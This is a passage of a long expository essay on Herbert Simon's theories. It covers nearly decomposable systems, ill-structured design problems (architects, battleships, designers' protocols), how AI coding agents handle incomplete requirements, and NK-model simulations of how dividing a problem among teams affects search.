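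In the hardest case, one group has a single very fit genotype with unfit neighbours, and the other has a slightly less fit genotype whose neighbours are nearly as fit. At a mutation rate of 0.1, the population ends up mostly in the second group. The Simon-Ando method predicts this correctly, although its mean-square error is nearly 0.2, while the least-squares method predicts the first group. At a mutation rate of 0.001, both methods do well, with errors on the order of 0.001. The choice of method therefore matters most when the links between groups are fairly strong, although neither method is very accurate then.

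### When the approximation fails

Weak links can have little effect for a long time and still determine where the system ends up. Suppose a particle moves from block A to block B with probability 0.001 per step, and back with the same probability. In the long run it spends half its time in each block. If the probability of moving from A to B is really 0.002, it spends only a third of its time in A, even though an error of 0.001 would hardly show in the first twenty steps. Stewart (1990), in *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, finds that such systems are in general quite sensitive to small errors like this. This is a practical problem because weak links are often the hardest to measure.

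A related difficulty is deciding what to treat as fixed. Over a few minutes, we can take the average temperature of room A as given and explain how the cubicles even out around it. Over a day, the average itself needs explaining. *Near-Decomposability and the Timescale Relativity of Causal Representations* (2022) makes the general point that the variables a model takes from outside may differ between time scales. A model of one room that is right for an afternoon's study may therefore be wrong for a year-long one.

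The summary also fails if a subsystem does not settle before its links to other subsystems begin to affect it. Yu and colleagues show this with a particle that moves among four states, grouped into two blocks of two. Only one state in the first block has a link to the second block, and the particle leaves through that link much faster than it moves between the two states of the first block. It therefore soon leaves the block if it starts in the linked state, but stays for a long time if it starts in the other. A summary that records only the particle's block is the same in both cases.

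Some subsystems have no single condition that they always settle into. A light switch, for example, stays up or down until somebody moves it. Linear systems cannot behave like this, but many real systems do. *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems* (2015) extends the theory to nonlinear systems whose subsystems are contracting, meaning that the effect of the starting condition dies away exponentially. If the subsystems move fast enough compared with the whole, the system behaves approximately as a stable sum of its parts. The result does not cover a switch, and a weak link that occasionally flips one can have a large, sudden effect.

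The subsystems may also all settle, but at such different speeds that they cannot all be summarised at the same time. Suppose one block settles in an hour and starts to affect its neighbours after four days, while the next block takes a year to settle. Each block has a period in which one number describes it well, but these periods do not overlap. Someone studying the fast block can summarise it after an hour, but has to follow the slow block in detail. Yu and colleagues give an example with this structure, to which the Simon-Ando theorem does not apply.

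### Measuring near-decomposability

The simplest measure is what Dayar and Stewart call the degree of coupling. Each state has a total probability of jumping to other blocks, and the degree of coupling is the largest of these probabilities. It is generally below 0.1 in a nearly decomposable chain, and it is 0.001 in Courtois's matrix. The corresponding figure for the building is 0.02, compared with a rate of 1 inside each room.

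*Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) separates two properties that Simon called near-decomposability. The structural property is that interactions are orders of magnitude stronger at lower levels of the hierarchy than at higher ones. The behavioural property is that subsystems are approximately independent in the short run and depend on one another only in aggregate in the long run. The distinction is useful because a system can have the structural property without the behavioural one.

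How quickly a subsystem evens out depends on the number and arrangement of its parts as well as the strength of the links between them. Suppose two corridors each have 100 cubicles in a row. Neighbours along a corridor exchange heat at a rate of 1, and each cubicle exchanges heat at a rate of 0.01 with the one facing it in the other corridor. The corridors look like the natural subsystems because the links along them are a hundred times stronger. However, differences along a corridor take about 1,000 units of time to fade, because heat has to pass through many cubicles to get from one end to the other, while facing cubicles even out in about 50. One thermometer per corridor would therefore not be enough to describe the temperatures at any time before the facing cubicles had evened out.

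A subsystem can also appear to hold together because nothing in it moves. Shpak and colleagues test for near-decomposability by comparing how much of a group stays in the group with how much leaves. If all genotypes are equally fit, almost any division into groups passes this test once the mutation rate is low enough. But a lower mutation rate slows movement inside the groups just as much as movement between them, so the groups are no closer to settling before they exchange members. Their approximation therefore did not improve at lower mutation rates, and its mean-square error stayed at about 0.08. When there are two equal peaks of fitness, selection pulls each group together at a rate that does not depend on mutation, so cutting the mutation rate from 0.01 to 0.001 reduced the error from the order of 0.01 to the order of 0.00001.

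Yu and colleagues avoid both problems with a measure called severability, which is the average of retention and mixing and has a maximum of 1. Retention is the probability that a wandering particle has not left a chosen group after a chosen length of time. Mixing measures how little the particle's position in the group depends on where it started. If we adapt the measure to continuous time, the severability of each room in the four-cubicle building peaks at about 0.98 near time 2. If we group A1 with B1 instead, severability at time 2 is only about 0.33.

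They tried the measure on a standard test model of a power network, made up of three copies of the same grid joined by a few lines. The measure identified the three grids, which scored about 0.75 to 0.81, while the two parts of an arbitrary division scored 0.61 and 0.65. Replacing one of the grids with a single variable hardly changed the simulated behaviour of the rest of the network, but when they replaced one of the arbitrary parts in the same way, the simulation went badly wrong. This replacement test is better evidence than a count of links because it checks whether the rest of the system behaves the same when a summary replaces the subsystem.

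Severability can be calculated one group at a time, and it allows groups to overlap or leave some members out. It also shows that whether a system is nearly decomposable depends on the period considered. In one of Yu and colleagues' networks, groups of five nodes stand out at short times and a looser group of 50 stands out at longer times, but the two never stand out at the same time.

### From temperatures to projects

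The theorem suggests a rule for dividing work. A team can do a piece alone if it will finish before changes elsewhere affect that piece, and afterwards the other teams need only a summary of the result. Suppose one team designs a car's seats while another designs the floor, and the floor team changes the mounting points at random times, about once every 26 weeks. By the same calculation as for Tempus and his telephone, if the seats take two weeks, the seat team has a 93% chance of finishing before a change arrives. If they take a year, the chance is about 14%.

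Once the seats are finished, the floor team needs to know their weight and where the bolts go, but not how the designers chose the fabric. While the seat team is still deciding between a folding seat and a fixed one, a single weight would not be a useful summary, so the floor team can either wait or follow the seat team's work in more detail. Similarly, a single thermometer is misleading until the temperature has evened out across the room.

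The comparison is loose because a task is not a linear dynamic system. In the building, a weak link has only a small effect in a short time, so the error from ignoring it grows gradually. But in a project, one message can suddenly make months of work useless. If the company decides to put a battery under the floor, the seat team may have to start again, even if the two teams had exchanged almost no messages until then.

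Heat evens out without anyone deciding it should, but a team can keep returning to the same choices, or stop at a design that depends heavily on its first idea. Nobody can therefore calculate a settling time from the structure of the task. The theorem also describes how a system changes over time, whereas coupling between choices can make two finished designs fit together badly.

Choosing the summary is also harder in a project than in the building. For the building, the mathematics shows which average or total to use, though even there the averages were misleading at first when all the heat passed between two cubicles. In a project, somebody has to guess which facts the other teams will need. If the seat team reports only weight and bolt positions, and the car later rattles at a certain speed, the floor team will also need to know how the seats vibrate.

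## What makes a problem ill-structured, and how do people solve one?

The seat designers may not find out that vibration matters until somebody drives the car. Simon's 1973 paper is about problems of this kind, in which new requirements keep turning up during the work. He thought that nobody could give a formal definition of a well-structured problem. Instead, he listed six requirements that people had proposed at one time or another, and called a problem well structured to the extent that it meets them:

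1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. At least one problem space can represent the starting state, the goal and every state that the solver might reach or consider on the way.
3. A problem space can also represent the moves between states, including illegal moves that the solver might want to consider.
4. One or more problem spaces can represent everything the solver could learn about the problem.
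5. If the solver has to act on the outside world, the problem space predicts the effects of every action with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation, and the solver can find the information it needs with a practicable amount of search.

The missionaries and cannibals puzzle meets all of them. It suits the General Problem Solver, an early program by Simon and Allen Newell, which compares the present state with the goal and looks for a move that reduces the difference. Reed (2015) explains in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* that if the boat holds three people, this method sends three across and brings one back. Simon then asked whether proving theorems and playing chess, two harder tasks that most people would call well structured, really are.

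### Theorems and chess

A program can check any proposed proof in formal logic, and the problem involves no outside world that could behave unexpectedly. But a solver that may consider only legal steps cannot work backwards from a formula it has not yet proved, which is often a good way to find a proof. A solver that may use only the language of the logic also loses other useful ideas, such as truth tables. Suppose the task is to show that, for any two statements P and Q, either P implies Q or Q implies P. (In formal logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.) Deriving this from axioms can take some ingenuity, but a truth table with four lines, one for each combination of true and false, shows that it always holds.

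If the solver has to list every resource for a proof before starting, a theorem is an ill-structured problem when its proof depends on an idea the solver has only partway through. The same theorem may be well structured for a solver who had that idea, such as using truth tables, from the beginning. In 1973, theorem-proving programs usually failed on difficult theorems, and people sometimes said the programs lacked ingenuity. Simon replied that ingenuity generally involves going outside the original problem space.

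A chess player also has to rely on an estimate of the best move, which is partly a prediction of how the opponent will reply. The opponent may do something else, and a player can take back a move made in thought but not one made on the board. After each exchange, the player therefore faces a new problem that the earlier analysis may not have covered. Simon concludes that chess is well structured "in the small", while the player considers one move, but ill structured over a whole game.

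Draughts, or checkers, shows how much a problem's structure depends on the solver's resources. In 2007, as Reed recounts, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer announced a program that would never lose. The game has about 500 billion billion possible positions, and the proof took hundreds of computers nearly two decades. Although the rules are the same, avoiding defeat is now a well-structured problem for a program that can consult Schaeffer's results, while a person at the board still has to guess.

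*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) cites Simon's paper but classes chess and Go as well structured. It defines a well-structured problem by its test, states and moves, and omits Simon's condition that the computation be practicable. Chess fits this definition, but the definition describes a problem for a player with unlimited time. Simon thought that people who found definite structure everywhere were confusing this idealised problem with the one a real player has to solve.

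Simon remarked that there are no well-structured problems, "only ISPs that have been formalized for problem solvers" (ISP stands for ill-structured problem). Somebody has to choose the states, the moves and the test before a program like the General Problem Solver can start. Critics had said that this preparation was the real problem solving and the program did only the easy part. Newell and Simon answered that, if so, a person given a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem, because the same preparation would serve for the rest. Their reply shows that preparation is not all of the work, though it may still be most of it, and Simon concedes that much of the effort goes into structuring problems. The reply also has less force for a task that nobody will repeat, such as designing an unusual house.

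### Designing a house

Simon's main example is an architect trying to be original. An architect who uses a standard plan has a much better structured problem, even with the same client and plot of land. Reed describes a similar difference among three experienced programmers who each planned a program to index a book. One retrieved most of the design from memory, another knew enough to work out a plan, and the third had to backtrack to correct deficiencies.

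The client tells the architect the size of the family or the number of rooms, and gives a budget, which Simon says the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Most of the design is still undecided. Simon thinks an architect might consider materials as unusual as camel hides and ice. Drawings and models also predict the finished building imperfectly. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though he presumably did not intend them to.

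Simon explains how people get from an ill-structured problem to a finished design by drawing on Walter Reitman's study of a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue. The composer started with hardly any constraints except that the result had to be a fugue, and added the others along the way. A fugue needs an exposition, an exposition needs thematic material, and so on. In the same way, the word "house" makes the architect think of a floor plan and a structure. Thinking about the structure brings up utilities, and utilities bring up heating.

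Once the architect gets to the heating, more requirements come from memory or a handbook. In Simon's example, the system must keep the house at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is −5 outside, and the outer walls lose heat at a known rate. Suppose that the walls and roof cover 4,000 square feet and lose 0.1 BTU (a unit of heat) per hour through each square foot for each degree of difference. The heating must then supply at least

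4,000 × 0.1 × 75 = 30,000 BTU per hour.

That is a well-structured problem, although nobody could have stated it before the house had walls. Simon claims more generally that the architect is nearly always working on a small problem like this one, while the design of the whole house meets none of his requirements for a well-structured problem.

In Simon's two-part machine, the problem solver works only on the immediate problem space, which holds the current goals, constraints and options. The other part, the noticing-and-evoking mechanism, monitors that space and any drawings and models. It can interrupt the problem solver at any time to add information from memory or replace information already in the space. Simon suggests building this mechanism from rules that pair a condition with an action. For example, noticing a heating system would bring up the lowest outdoor temperature. The same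 arrangement could run a chess program, in which patterns on the board bring up moves to consider, or a robot, which would get much of its new information from its surroundings instead of from memory.

Simon argues that even if somebody first collected all the relevant knowledge into one large, fixed problem, the solver would still have to find the right item at the right moment, and the problem would still seem to an observer to keep changing. He infers that ill-structured problems may differ from well-structured ones only in the size of the knowledge base.

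### Forgotten requirements and the battleship

The architect now decides that the living room should have a better view, and replaces 200 square feet of wall with a single sheet of glass that loses 1 BTU per hour per square foot per degree. The house needs another 200 × 0.9 × 75 = 13,500 BTU per hour, an increase of nearly half. The heating system correctly solved the original problem, but it is now too small, and an architect who is thinking about the view may not notice.

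Simon admits that people who follow his procedure and solve one subproblem at a time tend to neglect the connections between subproblems, undo earlier solutions, and forget the reasons for them. A finished house may pass every test the architect remembers to apply at the end and still violate a requirement that the design met earlier, and the architect may never think of some other requirements.

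Training reduces the damage because architects learn to divide the work in ways that cut fewer important connections. They can also settle some matters, such as style, early for the whole house. But the order of work then affects the result. An architect who draws the façade first will design a different house from one who starts with the rooms, even if neither chose between the two designs.

Simon cites Sir Oswyn Murray's 1923 account of British battleship design as evidence that real designers work like this. The Sea Lords first state the general features they want, such as speed and armour. The Director of Naval Construction sketches several schemes with estimates of size and cost, and the Sea Lords agree on the general lines. The naval constructors then draw the approximate shape of the hull. The engineers place the engines and funnels, the ordnance department places the guns, and other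 specialists add torpedoes, wiring, boats and wireless. When the drawings are nearly complete, some requirements usually turn out to conflict. The departments meet to find the compromises that harm the ship least, and about fourteen of them help settle the final details.

The navy has specialists to keep track of the design requirements, such as a torpedo director for the torpedoes, so it is less likely than a lone architect to overlook one. Simon is struck by how well structured each department's task appears. However, Murray's account is a summary that gives little detail about the work inside each department, and most work looks well structured when described so briefly. Murray also calls the stage at which the requirements conflict the most difficult and interesting one, so much of the difficulty lay in reconciling the departments' work rather than in their separate tasks.

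### Do designers work as Simon says?

*Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces* (Goel, 1992) reports on recordings of three professional designers thinking aloud. Each worked for two to three hours on one task, such as planning an automated post office for a university campus, while the experimenter played the client. Goel compared them with two students from published experiments who were solving the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit.

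Explicit deduction produced 41% of the statements in the puzzle recordings but only 1.3% in the design recordings. When the students followed a wrong path, they usually had to start again, having learned little except that the path was wrong. The designers set their partial solutions aside and came back to improve them, so their unfinished work was a much better source of stable intermediate forms. The designers also tried to change the problem by steering the client towards something they already knew how to do. An architect, for example, may persuade a client to renovate instead of building. The students didn't have this option, because changing the sum would have meant abandoning the puzzle they were given.

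Goel also counted connections between modules. The architect divided the post office into 34 modules and made about 83 of the 1,122 possible connections between them, or 7.4%. One student treated the six columns of the sum as modules and made six of 30 possible connections, or 20%. Goel concludes that the puzzle was more densely connected. He argues that this is because a carried digit always affects the next column, whereas a designer can choose which connections to ignore.

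The percentages are a little misleading, because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of modules. The architect made about 2.4 connections per module, and the student made one per module. The count also includes only the connections the architect paid attention to. If an architect forgot that the window affected the heating, that connection would be missing from the count, but the window would still affect the heating. Goel's figures are weak evidence that design problems are nearly decomposable, and they are just as consistent with Simon's worry about neglected connections.

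Goel found the two kinds of problem hard to tell apart at the level of individual states and moves. The differences appeared only in a more abstract description of the work. This finding is also consistent with Simon's claim that the same basic processes were enough for both.

Reed, who worked with Simon on the missionaries puzzle in 1975, reviewed four decades of later research and mostly agreed with him. In one experiment, people given a useful subgoal solved the five-missionary version in an average of 20 moves, while those not given one averaged 30. Reed argues that dividing a design into modules is like forming subgoals, except that designers go back to earlier modules and develop them further. He concludes that the same principles apply to all problems, but in different ways as problems become less structured. This claim is weaker than Simon's and fairly safe, because almost any activity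 counts as a search if it is described generally enough.

Relying on memory also has a drawback. In some of the research Reed reviews, people who saw examples before designing a new toy produced toys like the examples, even when they were told not to. Simon had expected a similar effect in his machine, because a solver fits new information into the formats it already has and so tends to keep its existing view of the problem.

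### Is there a problem before there is a design?

In *The Design Process*, a chapter of Howard's collection *Varieties of Thinking* (1990), Donald Schön argues that Simon takes the structure of a problem as given and explains only the search inside it, as if the solver were in a maze, discovering paths that were already there. Schön thinks that in real design, "running the maze changes the maze", because one new element can alter the meaning of all the others, as one added note can change a melody.

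Schön's examples come from social policy. People who describe welfare services as fragmented think they obviously should be put back together, like a broken bowl. If they described the same services as having grown up and become independent, the need for coordination would seem much less obvious. The description picks out certain facts and suggests what to do about them. In one of his dialogues, a student begins by saying that services for an old, blind man need to be whole again. The student then admits that they never were whole, and decides that what matters is treating the man as a whole person. This is a different problem, and the student did not find it by searching through a list of options.

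Schön's criticism is aimed at *The Sciences of the Artificial* and fits the 1973 paper less well. In that paper, the problem space changes all the time, and a metaphor such as the broken bowl could be one of the things memory supplies. But Simon says little about why one metaphor comes to mind instead of another, and that choice can determine nearly everything that follows.

Dorst (2006), in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, makes a similar complaint about the 1973 paper itself. Simon writes that the architect's problem "soon converts itself" into a well-structured one. Dorst replies that nothing in the example supports this, and that Simon is restating his assumption that people can solve only well-structured problems. He adds that a vague boundary between two kinds of problem does not show that they are the same kind. If what the problem becomes depends on each designer's memory and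 interpretation, two designers with the same brief may soon be working on different problems.

According to an empirical study by Dorst and Nigel Cross, designers develop the problem and the solution together, and neither is stable until an idea connects them. Dorst concludes that there may be no fixed design problem at any point in the process. He also cites Armand Hatchuel's comparison of friends looking for a good film in town with friends who decide to have a party. The first group can choose from what is showing, while the second has to work out what sort of party it wants, perhaps by trying things, and how to decide together.

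Much of this is compatible with Simon, who also says that the architect's goals are incomplete at the start and remain so after the client answers questions. The word "party" can bring food and music to mind, just as "house" brings heating to mind. The disagreement is over whether, at any given moment, the designer has a definite problem and a test for whether it has been solved. The heating calculation is clearly such a problem, but choosing a style for the house may not be, and Simon gives no evidence that most of an architect's day is more like the heating. To find out, somebody would have to ask designers, before they start on each part of a design, what would count as finishing it.

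Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, give a different reason why some problems lack an agreed test. Their examples of "wicked" problems include where to put a freeway and how to set a tax rate. They argue that a society whose members hold different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness, so no policy can simply be correct. A larger memory or a faster computer would not provide such a test. The source of a wicked problem is also hard to identify. Crime in the streets might be a symptom of moral decay or of a lack of opportunity, and each diagnosis calls for a different remedy.

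The battleship is a partial answer, since the departments involved also disagreed and reached a compromise. But they all wanted a good ship, and a Board had the authority to approve the final design. A government can likewise choose a route for the freeway, which gives its engineers a much better structured problem, but the people who lose their homes may still think it chose the wrong route.

### AI agents with incomplete instructions

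A language model resembles Simon's machine in some ways. Training gives it an enormous store of knowledge, and files and search tools can add more, but only the text in its context window can directly guide its next step. Because the window holds far more than a person can keep in mind at once, people may want to put everything relevant into it at the start, which is the alternative Simon rejected. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case that supports him. An agent was given some guidance once, and twenty turns later the guidance was still in its window but had never appeared in its visible reasoning. This does not prove that the guidance had no effect, since visible reasoning may leave out things that affected the model.

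The same work describes agents whose plans and partly written code still follow an earlier choice after the user has corrected it. It cites a 2025 experiment with more than 200,000 simulated conversations, in which 15 models did 39% worse on average when their instructions came over several turns instead of all together. It cautions that those models were not using tools or editing files, so the figure is weak evidence of how much coding agents lose. It recommends rewriting all the settled decisions into one specification that replaces the earlier discussion. *SpecFirst* (2026) applies the idea to agents that have to recreate an existing program. One agent first experiments with the program to find out what it does, then records the results in a file that serves the same purpose as the architect's drawings and stays intact when the system compresses the context.

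An agent that keeps its requirements can still fail if it never noticed that one was missing. *MarkovSim* (2026), an agent for engineering simulations, at first filled the gaps in an incomplete task with its own assumptions and started building. It now begins with a phase in which an agent drafts a specification, checks it against a list and talks to the engineer. This phase leaves some details for later, such as the exact properties of a material, much as the architect postpones designing the heating.

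*LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with information removed, concludes that current agents cannot reliably recognise gaps or ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. Some gaps are harmless because the agent can fill them itself, for instance by listing the files in a folder. Others concern what the user wants, which even a perfect memory could not supply. The usefulness of an answer also depends on when it arrives, as the undersized heating system shows. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that many earlier methods for deciding when to ask do not account for this.

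*SWE-Clar* (2026) tested two models that built software for a client, comparing an agent that asked all its questions before coding with one that could keep asking while it coded. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when all the questions came first, and seven only when they could continue. With the other model, the numbers were 29 and three. Later answers may unsettle earlier decisions and cause the agent to confuse old assumptions with current requirements. Simon feared something very similar for his architect.

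Agents should not always try to settle everything first. The client in such a test can answer on the first day, but an architect's client may not know what he wants until he sees a drawing. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tests agents in a situation closer to the architect's, in which the user adds requirements as the software develops. Another version of each task gives the same requirements at the start, so the benchmark can measure how much worse agents perform when the requirements arrive late.

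Some requirements are unknown to everyone because they are hidden in the material. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), an agent planned a deep change to a program of 717,000 lines. After the initial request and one exchange with the user, it wrote a specification that covered 110 files. It then checked the specification against the code in 14 separate sessions, which took about eight hours in all. It made roughly 85 corrections and raised the number of files to 160 as it found dependencies it had missed. The last session found nothing more, so the specification was ready to use. But the paper's title puts the change at 189 files, so all 14 checks apparently missed some dependencies.

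*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* objects that when AI has dealt with ill-structured problems, people have usually structured them first, leaving the machine a well-structured problem. This objection is an old one, and agents have since taken over part of the structuring. In *SpecFirst* and in the 717,000-line case, agents wrote the specifications themselves, but they could check their drafts against an existing program. An architect designing a new house has no such reference and has to propose designs to find out what the client will accept.

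## What does it cost to divide a problem in the wrong places?

People who divide a problem in the wrong places often end up with a solution that none of them can improve alone, even though a better one exists. Suppose a house has small windows and a small boiler. Larger windows alone would leave it cold, and a larger boiler alone would waste money, so an architect who considers one change at a time will keep both as they are. Yet enlarging both might improve the house. Simon saw that designers neglect such connections, but he did not work out how much worse this makes their designs. Later researchers estimated the loss with the NK model, a simple model of search that the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues introduced in the late 1980s to study how genes interact.

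### The NK model

An NK landscape has N choices, each with two settings, 0 and 1. Each choice makes a contribution that depends on its own setting and on the settings of K other choices. The score of a whole combination, which biologists call its fitness, is the average of the contributions:

F = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N.

A computer usually draws the contributions at random between 0 and 1. If K is 2, each contribution depends on three settings, so the computer draws eight numbers for each choice, one for every combination of those settings.

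A local peak is a combination of choices that no single change can improve. Someone who changes one choice at a time and keeps only improvements will stop at the first peak they reach, even if it is not the highest.

When K is 0, there is only one peak. Frenken, Marengo and Valente, in *Interdependencies, nearly-decomposability and adaptation*, give an example with three choices. The first contributes 0.2 at setting 0 and 0.7 at setting 1, the second contributes 0.6 or 0.9, and the third 0.8 or 0.5. Anyone can pick the better setting of each without looking at the others. The result is 110, which scores 0.8 and can be reached from any starting point in at most three changes.

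When K is N − 1, every contribution depends on every choice. A single change replaces all the contributions with new random numbers, so the searcher can't use the score of one combination to predict the scores of its neighbours. A combination is a peak if it scores higher than all N of its neighbours, which happens with probability 1/(N + 1). With 12 choices there are 4,096 combinations, and on average 4,096/13, or about 315, of them are peaks.

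Between these extremes, the number of peaks rises with K. At low K the peaks tend to share many settings, and the higher ones tend to attract searchers from more starting points, so stopping at the wrong peak does less harm. Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, studied very large landscapes in which K grows in proportion to N and each choice depends on the K choices that follow it. They proved that the number of nearly best combinations grows exponentially with N, and that many of them differ from one another in about half their settings. They also proved that, close enough to the top, no series of small changes leads from one to another without passing through worse combinations. A team with an excellent design may therefore have to make it worse before reaching a better one.

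### Three pairs of choices

A landscape with six choices can show the harm done by a bad division. Suppose the choices form three pairs. Each pair scores 0.6 at 00, 0.4 at 01 or 10, and 0.9 at 11, and the total score is the average of the three pairs' scores. This is an NK landscape with N = 6 and K = 1, but with values picked by hand. In the house, 00 would be small windows with a small boiler, and 11 would be large windows with a large boiler.

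A searcher starts at random, tries one change at a time and accepts any improvement. A pair that starts at 00 stays there, because either change lowers its score to 0.4. A pair that starts at 11 also stays. From 01 or 10, both changes are improvements, so the pair ends at 00 or 11 depending on which change the searcher tries first. The chance that a pair ends at 11 is therefore

1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2,

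and the chance that all three pairs do is one in eight.

Suppose a separate team takes each group of choices. The teams work in turn, and each tests every combination of its own choices while the other teams' choices stay fixed, then keeps the best.

| How the six choices are divided | Trials | Chance of finding the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Six single choices | 12 | 1 in 8 |
| The three true pairs | 12 | certain |
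| Three pairs that split every true pair | 12 | 1 in 8 |
| Choices 1–3 and choices 4–6 | 16 | 1 in 2 |
| Two true pairs together, and the third alone | 20 | certain |
| All six together | 64 | certain |

When each team controls one true pair, it has four settings to test, so the three teams find the best combination in 12 trials. Searching all six choices together takes 64. Teams with the wrong pairs do no better than teams with single choices, because no team controls both members of a true pair. Larger groups do not always help either. Two groups of three need more than 12 trials and still fail half the time because they split the middle pair.

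The teams can do even worse if they all work at once. Suppose two teams share a pair that stands at 01. The first team sees the other's 1 and switches to 1. At the same moment, the second team sees the first's 0 and switches to 0. The pair is now at 10, and in the next round it goes back to 01. It alternates this way indefinitely, with a score of 0.4, which is below that of the poorer peak.

When a division separates choices that depend on each other, teams can sometimes make up for it by taking repeated turns. Marengo and Dosi, in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, give an example with three binary choices in which 100 is the best combination and 010 the second best. One team controls the first two choices and another controls the third. From 111, the first team moves to 011, its best option while the third choice is 1. The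 second team then changes the third choice to 0, which gives 010, and the first team can now move to 100. If the first team had stopped after one turn, the two teams would have been left with the second-best combination.

### Giving up the best answer for speed

Few NK landscapes split as neatly as the three pairs. Frenken and colleagues looked for the smallest pieces that people could solve independently and still be sure of finding the best combination. In one set of 100 random landscapes with 12 choices each, the largest piece contained 11.89 choices on average, so these problems could barely be divided. Marengo and Dosi found that this happens even when K is very small. If each choice depends on the next, there are few links, but every division cuts at least one.

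This standard is strict because it demands the best combination from every starting point. Simon's satisficer would accept less, so Frenken and colleagues also measured how large the pieces must be to reach a score within a chosen distance of the best, such as 20%. As they allowed a greater distance, the pieces became much smaller. Smaller pieces save a lot of time, since a piece with s binary choices has 2^s settings and removing one choice halves the search.

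Marengo and Dosi show the trade-off by simulating two organisations. Both face a 12-choice problem that nobody can divide without risking the loss of the best answer. One organisation changes a single choice at each step, while the other may change any number together. The single-choice organisation is ahead for most of the first 180 steps, but it soon gets stuck at a local peak. The other finds the best combination, but only after more than 3,000 steps. Picking among the 4,096 combinations at random would take 4,096 tries on average. Brusoni and colleagues describe the same trade-off when they find that finer modules speed up the search but usually trap it.

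Frenken and colleagues simulated searchers who divided 12 choices into blocks of one, two, three, four, six or twelve, with 30 searchers for each block size. When the choices actually formed three independent blocks of four, all the searchers with blocks of four soon found the best combination. Those with smaller blocks got stuck, and so did some of those with blocks of six, whose boundary ran through the middle of a true block. Searchers who treated all 12 choices as one block were on course to find the best combination, but very slowly, and an organisation that improves slowly may not survive long enough to find it.

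Frenken and colleagues then added competition by replacing the 30 lowest-scoring searchers with copies of others after every ten steps. When the landscape split cleanly into blocks, the searchers using those blocks usually took over. When it did not split at all, searchers who divided it anyway displaced those who treated it as a whole, even though only the latter were sure to find the best combination eventually.

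The third landscape was nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. It had three modules of four choices, with links between all the choices inside each module and a single one-way link from each module to the next. Only a search of all 12 choices together could guarantee the best combination, but searchers who used blocks of four did better than those who tried to search all 12 together. Searchers who used blocks of three also did fairly well, although their blocks did not match the modules. When connections between modules are weak and time is short, people can therefore divide a problem somewhat wrongly and still do better than those who don't divide it.

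Marengo and Dosi argue that competition can select only among designs that somebody has tried. If every firm divides its problem too finely, the best design may never appear. They are replying to some economists' argument that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they had found the best option.

They also found that frequent change favours less division, which is surprising because writers on management often recommend modules for firms that have to adapt quickly. In this simulation the choices were fully independent, but the computer changed the ranking of the combinations from time to time. The more often the ranking changed, the larger the blocks of the surviving organisations became, until they stopped dividing the problem at all. A change sometimes left an organisation with a very poor combination, and from there altering many choices at once was more likely to help than a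 small step. But the simulation counts any change as one step, whether it alters one choice or all 12. Redesigning everything would usually take a firm much longer than changing a single part, so this result probably overstates the case for large blocks.

### Too many modules or too few?

*Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) quotes a press account of how Intel designed its Itanium computer chip. A team of up to 500 people split into groups, which worked on separate modules without knowing exactly how the modules would fit together. When they first put the modules together, in mid-1996, the chip was too large to manufacture economically. The engineers tried to shrink it, but the modules kept growing as rough designs became detailed ones. Intel solved this by switching to a manufacturing process that made every wire and transistor smaller. When the engineers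 then tried to speed up the slowest signals, they found that a change in one module could upset the timing of others and create work for several hundred people.

Intel's modules all had to share the area of one chip and keep to the same timing, so any division would have cut across those connections. The case therefore does not show that Intel had too many modules. To test whether the number of modules matters, Ethiraj and Levinthal built simulated firms and gave them problems whose true modules were known. Most links were within a module, and a few connected neighbouring modules. In every period, each team tried one random change to its part and kept it if that part's score rose, regardless of the effect on other parts.

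In the first simulation, ten firms started with the correct division of 30 choices into five modules, and the results were averaged over 100 runs. Scores rose quickly for about 25 periods, then more slowly as the firms reached local peaks. Firms did better if they could also replace a module with a higher-scoring one from another firm. Copying produced large gains at the start, and small changes inside each module produced most of the later gains.

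Ethiraj and Levinthal then gave firms too many or too few modules. Firms with too few improved slowly and tended to settle early on an inferior design. In firms with too many, work on one module kept disturbing work on the others, and in the extreme case the firms cycled through designs without improving. Moderate disturbance helped by moving firms away from poor designs before they settled on one. But overall, too many modules did more harm than too few, even when firms could copy modules.

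That seems to contradict the race in which the organisation with the finest division took an early lead. The results differ partly because the teams judge their changes differently. Marengo and Dosi's organisations keep a change only if the whole improves, so one that divides its work too finely gets stuck but never gets worse. Ethiraj and Levinthal's teams judge a change only by their own performance. If a marketing team does best when its choice matches the production team's, but the production team does best when the two choices differ, each team will keep reacting to the other, even if they take turns. Ethiraj and Levinthal got similar results when only one team could make a change in each period. An organisation that has to divide its work finely can therefore limit the damage by testing each change on the whole product, if that is feasible.

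### How hard is it to find the right division?

Ethiraj and Levinthal cite earlier work showing that the problem of designing large interacting systems is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Marengo and Dosi argue that finding the best division is harder than solving the problem itself. Their method starts with every choice in a separate block and checks whether searchers could reach the best combination from every other one. If not, it merges some blocks and checks again. This check requires a ranking of all the combinations, so anyone who can do it already knows the best one.

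A problem can also have far more possible divisions than solutions. Twelve yes-or-no choices have 4,096 combinations, but there are 4,213,597 ways to sort them into groups, so trying every division would be impractical.

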